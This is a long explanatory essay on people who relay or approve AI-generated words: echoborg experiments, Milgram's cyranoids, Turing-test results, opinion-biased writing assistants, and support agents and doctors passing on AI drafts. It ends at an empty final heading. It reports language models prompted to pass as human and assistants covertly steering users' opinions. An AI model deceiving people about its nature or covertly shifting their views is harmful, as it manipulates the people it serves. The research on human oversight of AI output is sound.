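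The result also complicates disclosure. If a hospital tells patients that a program wrote what they are hearing, their later complaints are more likely to reach the right department. But they may also ask fewer questions during the conversation, when answers would help most. However, Geetha Reddy, who shadowed for Cleverbot in research that Corti describes, found that people who knew about the chatbot still addressed her as though she could answer like a human. An organisation that discloses the source would do well to invite questions and have someone available who can answer them.

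### Small samples, long pauses and a human typist

The laboratory results come from very few people. Three of 20 people sensed a machine behind the shadower (95% confidence interval about 5% to 36%), while 14 of 21 sensed one behind the text (about 45% to 83%). The intervals do not overlap, so it is safe to conclude that the shadower made a difference in this experiment, but not that 85% of people would miss an echoborg. The figure for those who suspected acting or a script, 15 of 20, is also imprecise, with an interval of about 53% to 89%.

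Corti acknowledges that he and Gillespie did not work out in advance how many participants they needed, and that some of their experiments may have missed real effects. All three took place in one laboratory at the London School of Economics, with participants whose average age was between 24 and 29. The shadowers were all women, and each experiment without a human partner for comparison used only one shadower, whose manner could have affected the results. The researchers did not closely control details such as eye contact.

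Corti and Gillespie point out that the laboratory setting may have added to the suspicions of acting, as it may have in Milgram's pilot. But the setting is unlikely to explain them fully. In their earlier cyranoid study, only 3 of the 20 people who met a man speaking for himself thought his answers were scripted, a much smaller share than 15 in 20. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure comes from a questionnaire rather than an interview.

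The pauses are a bigger worry. In a sample of ten conversations with the shadower, the average delay before a reply was between four and six seconds, depending on the experiment and the chatbot. Shadowing accounts for only a fraction of a second of this. People can mistake a five-second wait for typing in a text chat, but in person it is awkward. The delay probably made the shadower seem stranger and the conversation less comfortable. It may also have made listeners less likely to suspect a machine, because they could attribute everything else that was odd to shyness. Corti and Gillespie did not vary the delay, so they cannot say which effect was stronger.

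The researcher caused much of the delay but also gave Cleverbot a good deal of help. Speech recognition was too slow and inaccurate, so the researcher listened from the next room, typed what the participant said, shortened long turns and read the chatbot's reply into a microphone. Cleverbot therefore received cleaner sentences than software would have produced, and the shadower copied the voice of someone who had followed the conversation and could give a nonsensical reply a natural intonation. Because Cleverbot had no consistent identity, the researcher also replaced its answers about its name, occupation and home, which are some of the most common questions between strangers, with fixed ones ("Kim", a psychology student from London).

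The text version was also an odd comparison, because participants spoke aloud and then read the replies, which is not how most people communicate with a stranger in another room. Some may have suspected a computer because of this set-up rather than the words. If so, the experiment overstates both how readily people recognise a chatbot by its text and how much difference a human body makes.

### What a fluent source would change

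The chatbots are the main limit on how well these experiments apply today. There appears to be no published echoborg experiment from 2025 or 2026 that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The best available evidence comes from studies of whether people can recognise such a model when no person relays its words.

In text conversations, people often cannot tell a machine's words from a person's. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used the same three-party test as Corti and Gillespie. Each judge chatted by text with two hidden partners at once, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. According to a summary in *Who are you?* by Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human in 73% of games when it was told to adopt a persona. By contrast, none of Corti and Gillespie's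 21 judges had picked Cleverbot by text. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes the work as the first to find that, in Turing's form of the test, judges took models for human as often as they did actual people.

The instructions mattered a great deal. With the right prompts, Jones told UC San Diego, models can match people's tone, directness, humour and fallibility. In 2014 an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with limited English, which gave it an excuse for its mistakes. Corti and Gillespie argued that such successes usually owe more to what judges expect than to better technology. Expectations no longer explain all of the change, since GPT-4.5 beat real people in a direct comparison, but a model that isn't prompted to sound like a person may still be easy to spot.

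Judges in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine, and their only task is to identify it, while a customer or patient has other things to think about. A much larger experiment, which Wellyanto and colleagues also summarise, gave more than 1.5 million players two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. The players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot, where guessing would give 50%. These players were also looking for a machine, and people who are not looking would presumably do worse.

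Speech has been harder for machines to imitate. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and reply aloud, and none passed as human. In the weakest case, listeners judged only 7% of the responses to be human. The sound of the voice was part of the problem, since even scripts that closely resembled real conversations failed to pass when a synthetic voice read them. The systems also had trouble understanding speech and reasoning about the conversation.

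An echoborg that uses a modern language model is worrying because the model's words can pass as human in text, and the relay supplies a human voice and face, which machines still lacked in early 2026. The relay would not make up for poor understanding or long pauses, but a system that takes in speech directly does not need a typist, which removes one cause of delay.

If this is right, the 2015 results would not simply recur. Participants then noticed strange replies and blamed the woman who spoke them. A fluent source would give few strange replies, so listeners would have little to blame on anyone. Ratings from Corti and Gillespie's Turing test also suggest this, since the human volunteer's words seemed natural with or without a shadower. Conversations would be more pleasant, but listeners would lose the warning that strange replies gave them. A wrong dose or deadline can be stated fluently,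 and a listener who does not already know the right answer has no reason to doubt it. Catching such errors would then fall to the relay, who by definition does not check the words.

Experience may partly offset this. *Human or Machine?* found that people's ability to tell humans from machines depended more on experience than on demographics. Younger people did better than older people, which the study attributes to their more frequent contact with AI, and it suggests that AI systems may become harder to mistake for humans as the public grows familiar with them. But the study tested people on machine voices, and skill at recognising an artificial voice would not help when a human relay is speaking.

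Knowing the speaker might help more. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program imitated a volunteer using ten years of private messages. The imitation failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Their own experiment gave less clear results. They built a program to imitate one of the researchers, then asked 20 friends and colleagues to chat by text with two partners and pick out the real one. When the partners were the researcher and the program, participants chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. When the partners were the program and a friend imitating the researcher, they picked the program in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

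The game was also harder than real life because its rules barred the personal questions that would have revealed the answer. A family doctor's long-standing patients may therefore be more likely to notice borrowed words than a bank's customers, who have never spoken to the agent before.

As more people learn that anyone might be relaying an AI, they will also suspect those who speak for themselves. In an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, judges recognised real people as human only 66% of the time, mistaking about a third of them for machines. In a three-party test, a judge who picks the model as the human also labels the real person a machine. The 2015 participants mistook a program's words for a person's, and listeners today may just as easily make the opposite mistake. Only a record of where the words came from can settle which mistake they have made.

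## What relaying does to the person who speaks

A shadower hears each mistake a fraction of a second before the listener does, and so is the first person who could catch it. That would take some spare attention, which experienced shadowers seem to have. Gillespie and Corti have run several hundred conversations through shadowers, and their experts reported that they could easily keep going for a long time because they didn't have to think about what to say. Beginners also learn quickly. In videos from 1981 that Corti describes, Milgram taught people to shadow just after they had unknowingly talked to a shadower themselves. After a few minutes' practice, they were good enough to shadow for him in the next conversation.

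### Understanding without judging

Shadowers understand what they repeat, even though they may not have to think about what to say. In the 1970s, the psychologist William Marslen-Wilson found that even people who repeated speech only a quarter of a second behind the speaker made mistakes that usually fitted the grammar of the sentence so far. In *Sentence Perception as an Interactive Parallel Process* (1975), he had people shadow recorded sentences in which he had distorted some of the words. They often said the proper word instead of the distorted one, mostly where it suited the grammar and meaning of the sentence, whereas someone merely copying sounds would have repeated the distortion.

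People also seem to shadow less well when they don't understand what they are saying. Holmes and Pick recount that Milgram once had a young man say that Plato was a great philosopher, and the young man said "falafeler" instead. Milgram blamed his lack of education. Milgram also had a woman speak French to a journalist from France, and she stumbled over the pronunciation.

This evidence is compatible with what the practised shadowers reported. Shadowing spares people only the effort of composing a reply, and they can hardly avoid understanding a plain sentence in their own language.

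Judging a sentence takes more than understanding it. Suppose a source says "take two tablets every four hours" and the word "tablets" is garbled. A shadower can restore the word from the rest of the sentence, but to know whether two is too many, they would have to know something about the medicine and the patient, and stop to think about them. Restoring the word also makes the source sound more reliable than it was. A shadower's understanding can therefore help hide a source's faults, even though an overseer would need the same understanding to find them.

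### Shadowing for Cleverbot

Geetha Reddy, who shadowed for the chatbot Cleverbot, has described what it is like to repeat words that make no sense. Her account appears in *The researcher as experimental subject* (Corti, Reddy and colleagues, 2015), which argues that psychologists should take part in their own experiments and report what they felt. Reddy had a series of ten-minute conversations and took detailed notes after each one. The researchers told some of the people she met about the chatbot beforehand and the others only at the end, but in both cases she spoke "none of her own thoughts".

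Reddy found shadowing much harder than she had expected. Cleverbot often produced irrelevant or nonsensical statements, which she had to say with a straight face, and several times she had to suppress laughter at them or at people's reactions. When the conversation turned to something that interested her, she was frustrated that she could not say what she thought. She felt able to clear up misunderstandings, but the experiment did not allow it. She also found some moments personally awkward, such as when the chatbot discussed "her" sexual orientation, or when men flirted with her even though they knew a program was choosing the words.

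Reddy must have been judging the words as she spoke them, because she found them funny. This suggests that people can shadow and judge at the same time, at least when a mistake is glaring. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had some epistemic access but almost no causal power, because she was instructed not to use her own words.

She was more conscious of her expressions than usual and put much of her effort into controlling them, trying to keep smiling however strange the conversation became. If she had winced or laughed, the other person would have been warned that she found the answer absurd, but she hid this by smiling. Employers who ask staff to stay pleasant while reading out a program's answers may be asking them to suppress the same warning.

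This account comes from one person, who was helping to run the research. Cleverbot's mistakes were also unusually easy to spot. A fluent language model would make far fewer mistakes that a shadower might laugh at, so relaying a modern system is probably closer to the ease that practised shadowers reported than to Reddy's struggle with Cleverbot. People who find relaying effortless may also have less reason to wonder whether the words are right.

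Even when a shadower admits to relaying someone else's words, the admission can come from the source. In one of Milgram's 1981 videos, a shadower tells an interactant that she has been speaking Dr Milgram's words. Holmes and Pick think, from the way she speaks, that she was still repeating what Milgram said.

### Arguing for a terrible plan

In another study in the same paper, Corti had shadowers argue for something that, unlike Cleverbot's nonsense, would have been dangerous outside the laboratory. The study used the Subarctic Survival Situation, an exercise in which a group must decide which supplies matter most for staying alive. Corti, then 25, sat in a soundproof room and argued through a shadower for a strategy that was terrible by the standards of the exercise's author.

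He spoke through a 22-year-old man in four groups and a 44-year-old man in four others. Each group had four to eight participants, with an average age of about 24, and was given 15 minutes to discuss the problem. The participants knew that a researcher was watching, but they thought the shadower was an ordinary member of the group.

Corti noticed that the groups treated the same bad plan differently depending on who presented it. They asked the older man many more questions, so Corti had to invent many more justifications on the spot. They also made more supportive comments to him, which Corti attributed to his being by far the oldest person there. With the younger man, Corti had fewer chances to speak, and whenever he got one, he felt a strong urge to speak for longer and with more emphasis. His tone also became more serious and measured.

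The plan apparently seemed more credible than it deserved because the man relaying it was older. The participants may have assumed that someone with twenty more years of experience had thought it over, when he was only repeating it. Asking questions did not protect them either. The earlier echoborg research suggested that people ask more questions when the speaker has a human body, which should help to expose mistakes, but a quick-witted source, including a language model, can answer questions about a bad plan with bad reasons that sound good.

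Corti's observations are suggestive at best. He used only one shadower of each age, so the groups may have been responding to the men's voices or manners. He also knew which man he was speaking through, and his own behaviour could have produced some of the differences he noticed. Corti and colleagues present the study as an account of the source's experience and do not include either shadower's views. It would be useful to know whether the two men realised how bad the plan was, and whether arguing for it made it seem better to them.

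### Compliance by design

Both men, like Reddy and the other shadowers in these experiments, had agreed beforehand to say whatever came through the earpiece. Their compliance was part of the method, so it shows little about how willing people are to pass on bad advice.

None of the cyranoid and echoborg experiments described so far gave shadowers both false or objectionable words and a real chance to refuse them, so they provide no catch rate for people in the shadower's position. A pure relay's catch rate of zero follows from the definition of a relay and is not a finding about human nature.

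Milgram was curious about the shadower's experience from the start. In a November 1977 lab report, which Corti found among Milgram's papers, he asked how aware shadowers are of what they repeat and what would happen to someone who shadowed for days, weeks or months. But his later plans concentrated on the listener and the source, and he thought that the shadowers' freedom to refuse protected them enough.

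Some reviewers of Milgram's grant application were less confident. Holmes and Pick quote Jerome Bruner, Milgram's former mentor at Harvard, who wrote that the shadower was "bound to experience the effect of messages that he transmits" and urged Milgram to monitor such effects. Another reviewer asked what would happen to shadowers who had to deliver arguments they did not believe, and wanted Milgram to investigate this on theoretical and ethical grounds.

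A person can wear an earpiece without becoming a relay. Holmes and Pick note that clinical psychologists had used similar devices since the 1950s to train students. In experiments in the early 1970s, psychologists watched mothers with their children and advised the mothers by radio on how to comfort or discipline the children. The mothers received prompts rather than lines to repeat, so they still had to decide what to say.

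### Told what to do and told what to say

Milgram linked cyranoids to his obedience experiments in a letter of 9 October 1983 to Stuart Albert, a psychologist who had taught at the City University of New York. According to Corti, Milgram wrote that the experimenter had dictated the obedience participants' actions, whereas a source dictates a shadower's words.

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) ordered 40 people to punish a "learner" with increasingly severe electric shocks, using a generator with 30 switches and labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner worked for Milgram and received no shocks, but the participants did not know this. Twenty-six of them obeyed to the end, and 14 stopped earlier.

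In both situations, the person in the middle carries out someone else's instructions while a third person bears the consequences. Both also make it easier to shift responsibility, though in opposite directions. Someone who presses a switch can hold the experimenter responsible. Milgram pointed out in his grant application that the source in a cyranoid has another person "to absorb and appear responsible" for the words, and he wondered whether sources would therefore say things they would not say in person. If a source relies on the shadower to take the blame while the shadower feels the source is in charge, neither may feel responsible. When the source is a program, it feels no responsibility, so only the shadower, the employer and whoever built or configured the program can.

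Milgram's obedience results should not be used to predict how many relays would pass on harmful words. His participants did not know what the experiment was about, whereas shadowers know the arrangement and have agreed to it. Relays also have less time to object. Each switch gave Milgram's participants another chance to stop, but a shadower speaking a syllable behind the source has no such pauses. Relays are also less likely to realise that there is anything to object to. Milgram's participants had reason to think that they were hurting someone, and late in the experiment they heard the learner pounding on the wall, whereas a support agent who gives a customer the wrong deadline is more likely to be thanked.

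Psychologists also disagree about why Milgram's participants obeyed. The usual explanation is that people hand over responsibility to an authority. *Working Toward the Experimenter* proposes instead that participants identified with the experimenter's goals and tried to help achieve them. Reddy's behaviour fits this second explanation better. She was on the research team, and her constant smiling looks more like an effort to make the experiment work than passive submission.

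The two explanations suggest different remedies. If relays comply because they think they have no say, an employer can give them clear permission to refuse. If they comply because they believe in the project, that permission may change little, since they don't want to refuse. The employer would then do better to treat catching mistakes as part of doing the job well.

### Does saying something make people believe it?

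Milgram considered the source's control over the shadower superficial. According to Holmes and Pick, he argued that the source controlled what a person said without first acting on deeper levels of personality. Albert was less sure, and in his reply of November 1983 he suggested that people who listen to their own words may decide they are not quite who they thought they were. This resembles self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour.

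Psychologists have studied how saying something affects the speaker's beliefs since the 1950s. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words and beliefs conflict. The $20 gave students enough reason to lie, but those paid $1 could ease their discomfort by deciding that the task had not been so dull.

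On this account, people whose job is to relay words should be fairly safe from coming to believe them, because they can tell themselves that they are only doing what they are paid for. But in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test of a related experiment in 39 laboratories, with almost 4,900 participants. Compared with people who wrote a neutral essay, those who wrote against their own views shifted towards the position they had argued for. Emphasising that they were free to decline made no significant difference. Having no choice about the words may therefore offer less protection than the theory implies.

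How much the speaker composes may matter more. Bert King and Irving Janis found in 1956 that people who improvised a talk from a script changed their opinions more than people who read the script aloud. Shadowers resemble the people who read aloud, so the finding gives some support to Milgram's view that the effect on shadowers is superficial. But it also suggests that people who help choose the words may be more open to influence.

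### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who write with an AI assistant can mix its words with their own, which puts them further along the continuum that Milgram imagined. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept the suggestions word by word, ask for new ones or ignore them.

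For some writers, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good, and for others that it is bad. Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the texts. On average, the assisted texts leaned further towards the assistant's side than those of unassisted writers, by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5), a measure of how much individual texts vary.

On average, the writers wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and about 25% together with the model, and accepted only 11.5% whole from it. About one in four accepted nothing from the model. People who spent less than 160 seconds on the task leaned furthest towards the model's view, but even those who took four to six minutes leaned towards it (*d* = 0.34).

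After the task, the researchers asked everyone whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media. The effect sizes on opinion were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the writing. One possible reason for the difference is that some writers let through sentences they did not believe. To that extent they were relaying the model's opinion, but some also came to share it.

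Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% of writers thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% believed it had influenced their argument. When it agreed with them, 10% noticed the imbalance.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, and they compared writing with the assistant only to writing without it. Their results therefore could not show whether writing with the assistant had any effect beyond that of reading its arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others addressed both problems in two further experiments, published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes these experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

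In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured testing, and others first read a list of the AI's arguments. On a five-point scale, those with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. This is about the same average shift as half of them moving one full step, for example from "not sure" to mild agreement. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

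In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

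It is still unclear how much of this comes from the act of writing. In the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, so seeing the words may be enough. But people who reject every suggestion may differ from other writers, which would make them hard to compare with the whole control group. The list had a weaker effect, which seems to suggest that writing is the cause, but the assistant also presented its arguments repeatedly, just as people were deciding what to say. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. Her candidates were dissonance, self-perception, and one side's arguments coming to mind more easily.

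If hearing an argument at the right moment is enough to change a person's mind, shadowers and call-centre staff who read out a program's views all day may gradually adopt them. If the effect depends on composing, they may be less likely to adopt those views than colleagues who edit the program's drafts. The experiments measured only short-term changes, so Milgram's question about weeks or months of relaying remains open.

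The results are more directly troubling for reviewers, because the writers in these experiments could reject every suggestion, as a reviewer can. Their opinions still shifted, even though in the first study they wrote most of their sentences themselves. A reviewer has to compare a draft with an independent idea of what it should say. If the drafts gradually change that idea, a biased draft will start to look normal, and the catch rate may fall even though the reviewer is as careful as before. The experiments did not test this directly. They also dealt with contested political and social questions, and a pharmacist's knowledge of the correct dose may be harder to shift.

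Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Before they open the draft, reviewers could similarly note what they would decide. The experiments did not test this precaution either, and it would take up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

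## Support agents and doctors who send AI-drafted replies

The volunteers who wrote with an opinionated assistant lost nothing if they let a bad sentence through. Support agents and doctors send AI-drafted replies under their own names, and the customer or patient may act on them. They can rewrite or discard each draft, so the job does not force them to only relay the AI's words. Their employers can log what they do with each draft, which gives researchers thousands or even millions of decisions to study.

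### Support agents who follow suggestions

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of this kind. It examined 5,172 customer-support agents at a Fortune 500 firm that sells business software, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recounts on his technology blog. An AI assistant monitored the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies in real time. The agents could ignore or edit the suggestions and remained responsible for the conversation.

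The firm introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare how agents' work changed after they got access with how it changed over the same months among agents still waiting. A busy season or a new product would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison. The method is weaker than random assignment because managers may have started with teams that were about to improve anyway.

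Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more chats per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled agents gained little and had slightly worse conversations. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. According to Stanford's business school, the tool had learned from millions of transcripts what the most successful agents were doing right. Novices who followed its suggestions were therefore often using the methods of more skilled colleagues.

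In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, the researchers counted an agent as following a suggestion if the agent clicked to copy it or typed something very similar, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*. On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. At first, the rate was 37% for agents with less than three months in the job and 30% for those with more than a year. Both groups followed more suggestions over time, and the experienced agents caught up. Productivity rose 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions and almost 25% among the fifth who followed the most.

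This is weak evidence that the agents gradually stopped thinking, because the log looks the same whether an agent reads a good suggestion and approves it or sends it unread. If the suggestions are usually good, a reviewer should follow more of them after finding that out. The log also records agents as following a suggestion when they would have written the same sentence anyway.

Nor do the 62% of suggestions that agents ignored show that they were exercising judgement, since an agent may simply have started typing before the suggestion appeared. Suppose 5% of suggestions were wrong. The overall rate of 38% could then arise in two very different ways:

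- Agents spot every wrong suggestion. They follow 40% of the good ones and none of the wrong ones, and 0.95 × 40% = 38%.
- Agents pay no attention to whether a suggestion is right. They follow 38% of the good ones and 38% of the wrong ones.

Agents in the second case still catch 62% of wrong suggestions, but only because they ignore 62% of all suggestions. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing which suggestions were wrong, and the researchers' measure of following doesn't include this. A 15% rise in output doesn't distinguish them either, because average output could easily rise that much even if a small number of answers were harmful.

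Two other findings give indirect evidence. Agents who had used the assistant remained more productive than before even when its suggestions were unavailable, so they had evidently learned something and were not just passing text along. But Wladawsky-Berger quotes the economists as saying that top agents increasingly followed the suggestions even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. These agents were the best placed to notice that their own answers were better. They may have deferred to the assistant or knowingly accepted a slightly worse answer to save effort.

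The economists also worry about what happens to the assistant if the best agents it learns from write fewer answers of their own. When one of those agents sends on the assistant's mistake, it could then become training data credited to a successful agent.

### Suggestions that did not fit the problem

A trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, comes closer to showing what agents do with bad suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 agents who had been answering customers of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. These agents could send the assistant's text with one click, copy and edit it, or write their own.

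Agents used the assistant's suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and in about four-fifths of those they sent the text unedited. Over the four weeks, they sent unedited suggestions increasingly often, while the rate of editing stayed about the same. Nearly 18% of the agents never used the assistant, and about 6% used it in every chat.

At the end of each chat, the agent had to record the customer's type of problem, such as a refund or a repair. Ni and colleagues compared this record with the type of problem the AI's text referred to.

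| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Used the suggestion when it matched the recorded problem | Used it when it did not match |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 22.8% | 19.1% |
| Lowest-rated fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest-rated fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

Agents used mismatched suggestions less often than matching ones, but the difference was less than four percentage points. It should have been much larger if they had been judging the diagnosis carefully. Ni and colleagues consider the gap similar for the lowest-rated and highest-rated agents, and so see no evidence that the best agents were better at detecting errors. In relative terms, though, the highest-rated agents cut their use by about a fifth when the suggestion did not match, and the lowest-rated by only about a twelfth, which hints at somewhat better judgement among the highest-rated.

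A mismatch is only a rough sign of an error. Ni and colleagues identified the AI's diagnosis by keywords and counted many vague suggestions as mismatches, although an agent could sensibly send "How may I help you?" whatever the problem was. This makes the agents look less careful than they were. But an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might also have recorded it at the end of the chat. The error would then count as a match, which would make the agents look more careful than they were.

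The agents took six to eight seconds on average to decide, which is enough time to read two lines of text but probably not to check them against a customer's order history. In a survey of 834 agents five months later, two-thirds said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy. But in the logs, agents used it slightly less when they were handling more chats at once, so their own accounts are not a reliable guide to when they relied on it. About half said they tended to follow it in complex cases, compared with 28% for simple ones. Agents most need help with complex cases, but wrong suggestions are also hardest to recognise in them.

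Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their customers gave slightly higher ratings. But those customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of all chats. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve problems. The customers were evidently rating how the conversation went, so a company that relied on their ratings could wrongly conclude that its answers had improved.

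When agents used the assistant, customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes" or "okay". Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that agents were leading the conversation more actively. But an agent may realise from a photograph of a broken zip that the diagnosis is wrong, and these agents received fewer such clues.

Access to the assistant lowered the ratings of the highest-rated fifth of agents by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and raised their rate of repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues do not think these agents relied on bad suggestions, since the agents used the assistant less than most. They suggest that the best agents turned to other customers after the quick AI-assisted opening and were slow to come back. The statistical evidence for these longer absences is fairly weak, and Ni and colleagues say it does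 not prove the cause. If they are right, an assistant can make a good reviewer worse by drawing the reviewer's attention elsewhere.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Neither study of support agents had an independent record of which suggestions were wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by planting the errors themselves, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. A patient portal is a secure website where patients can write to their doctors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

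- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only one of the 20 doctors corrected the errors in all four faulty drafts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. So four to eight doctors edited each draft without adequately addressing the error. Records of how often staff edit drafts are therefore poor evidence that staff are checking what the drafts say.

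PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Since 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, about 15% of all the replies went out with a serious error, compared with 22% if the doctors had sent every draft unchanged.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, but only 70% that they were accurate. If all 20 answered every question, at least four doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy but did not agree that they were accurate. Perhaps they trusted the drafts as a starting point, which would be reasonable if they had then corrected the errors.

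Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, the catch rate could be even lower in a real clinic where serious errors are rarer. They also suggest that a plausible answer can stop a doctor from thinking of other diagnoses. A doctor who opens a draft about stomach viruses can tidy the wording without asking what is wrong with the child, which they would have to do if they wrote the reply from scratch.

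With only 20 doctors and four errors, the catch rate of one third is a rough estimate. The doctors may have been more careful than usual because researchers were studying them, or less careful because no real patient was waiting. All of them worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the same problems without one. This matters more for some errors than for others, because a doctor writing alone could well overlook ketoacidosis at the end of a long day but would be unlikely to give vaccination advice they knew was out of date.

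### What clinicians do with real drafts

In real clinics, staff have left most of the drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several pilots in which GPT-4 drafted replies to real patients. English and colleagues found that nurses, medical assistants and doctors used 12% of the drafts. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, the average use rate was 20%. Afshar and colleagues recorded a rate of 17.5% among doctors, and 35.8% at a later follow-up that included nurses. In their pilot, 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

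This is far below the 35% to 45% in the simulation, partly because the simulation asked doctors to review and edit every draft, while clinicians in a pilot can close a poor one and write their own reply. But a clinician who discards a draft hasn't necessarily caught an error. The draft may be correct but too long, and the clinicians in Garcia and colleagues' study complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy.

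Even so, discarding drafts may protect patients more than checking them does. In a study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had cancer doctors assess AI drafts for invented patient messages, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include about 70 dangerous ones. If clinicians used 200 of the drafts, chosen without regard to quality, about 14 would be dangerous, and if they caught a third of those, they would send about 9. If they used all 1,000 and caught the same share, they would send about 47.

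These figures combine different studies, and clinicians probably discard bad drafts more often than good ones, so the real numbers would differ. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But if drafts improve enough that clinicians use most of them, patients will lose the protection of clinicians' habit of ignoring drafts, and will depend much more on how well clinicians check them.

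More recently, researchers at Dartmouth College compared drafts from six commercial AI tools with the replies doctors would write, using 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that such faults can give doctors more editing to do. But the comparison uses doctors' replies as the standard, so it could count a useful sentence as a fault because a busy doctor would have left it out.

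### Whether patients can tell, and whether anyone tells them

Patients are not much better than chance at recognising an AI's reply. In 2023 Nov and colleagues showed 392 Americans a mixture of replies from ChatGPT and from clinicians, and on average they identified the author correctly about 65% of the time. In a small later study by Yan and colleagues, five patient advisers could not tell the two apart for 76% of messages. Hu and colleagues summarise both studies. Identifying the author is harder still when a doctor has partly rewritten an AI's draft, because the reply then has two authors.

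Cavalier and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Hu and colleagues also review, tested how patients react when told that AI helped write a reply. They showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee replies to three invented messages about a minor, a more serious and a very serious matter. Doctors wrote some of the replies and lightly edited AI drafts for the others. Participants preferred the AI-drafted replies at every level of seriousness, whether or not a notice disclosed the use of AI. The notice made them slightly less satisfied, and they liked its shortest version best.

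A hospital therefore has little to lose by being open. But the participants had volunteered to advise a health system, and they were rating replies to other people's problems. Their preference is also little evidence that the replies were right. In another study in the review, Kim and colleagues found that lay readers' satisfaction did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the information. Similarly, Taobao's customers gave higher ratings without getting better solutions.

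The wording of a notice can mislead patients. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain that ends by saying part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" a named person. That line was in the draft before the doctor replied, so a doctor who sends the draft unchanged falsely assures the patient that someone edited it. Software could avoid this by adding the line only after an edit, but even an edited reply may still contain an error from the draft, as Biro and colleagues' simulation with doctors showed.

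### Does the time saved justify the missed errors?

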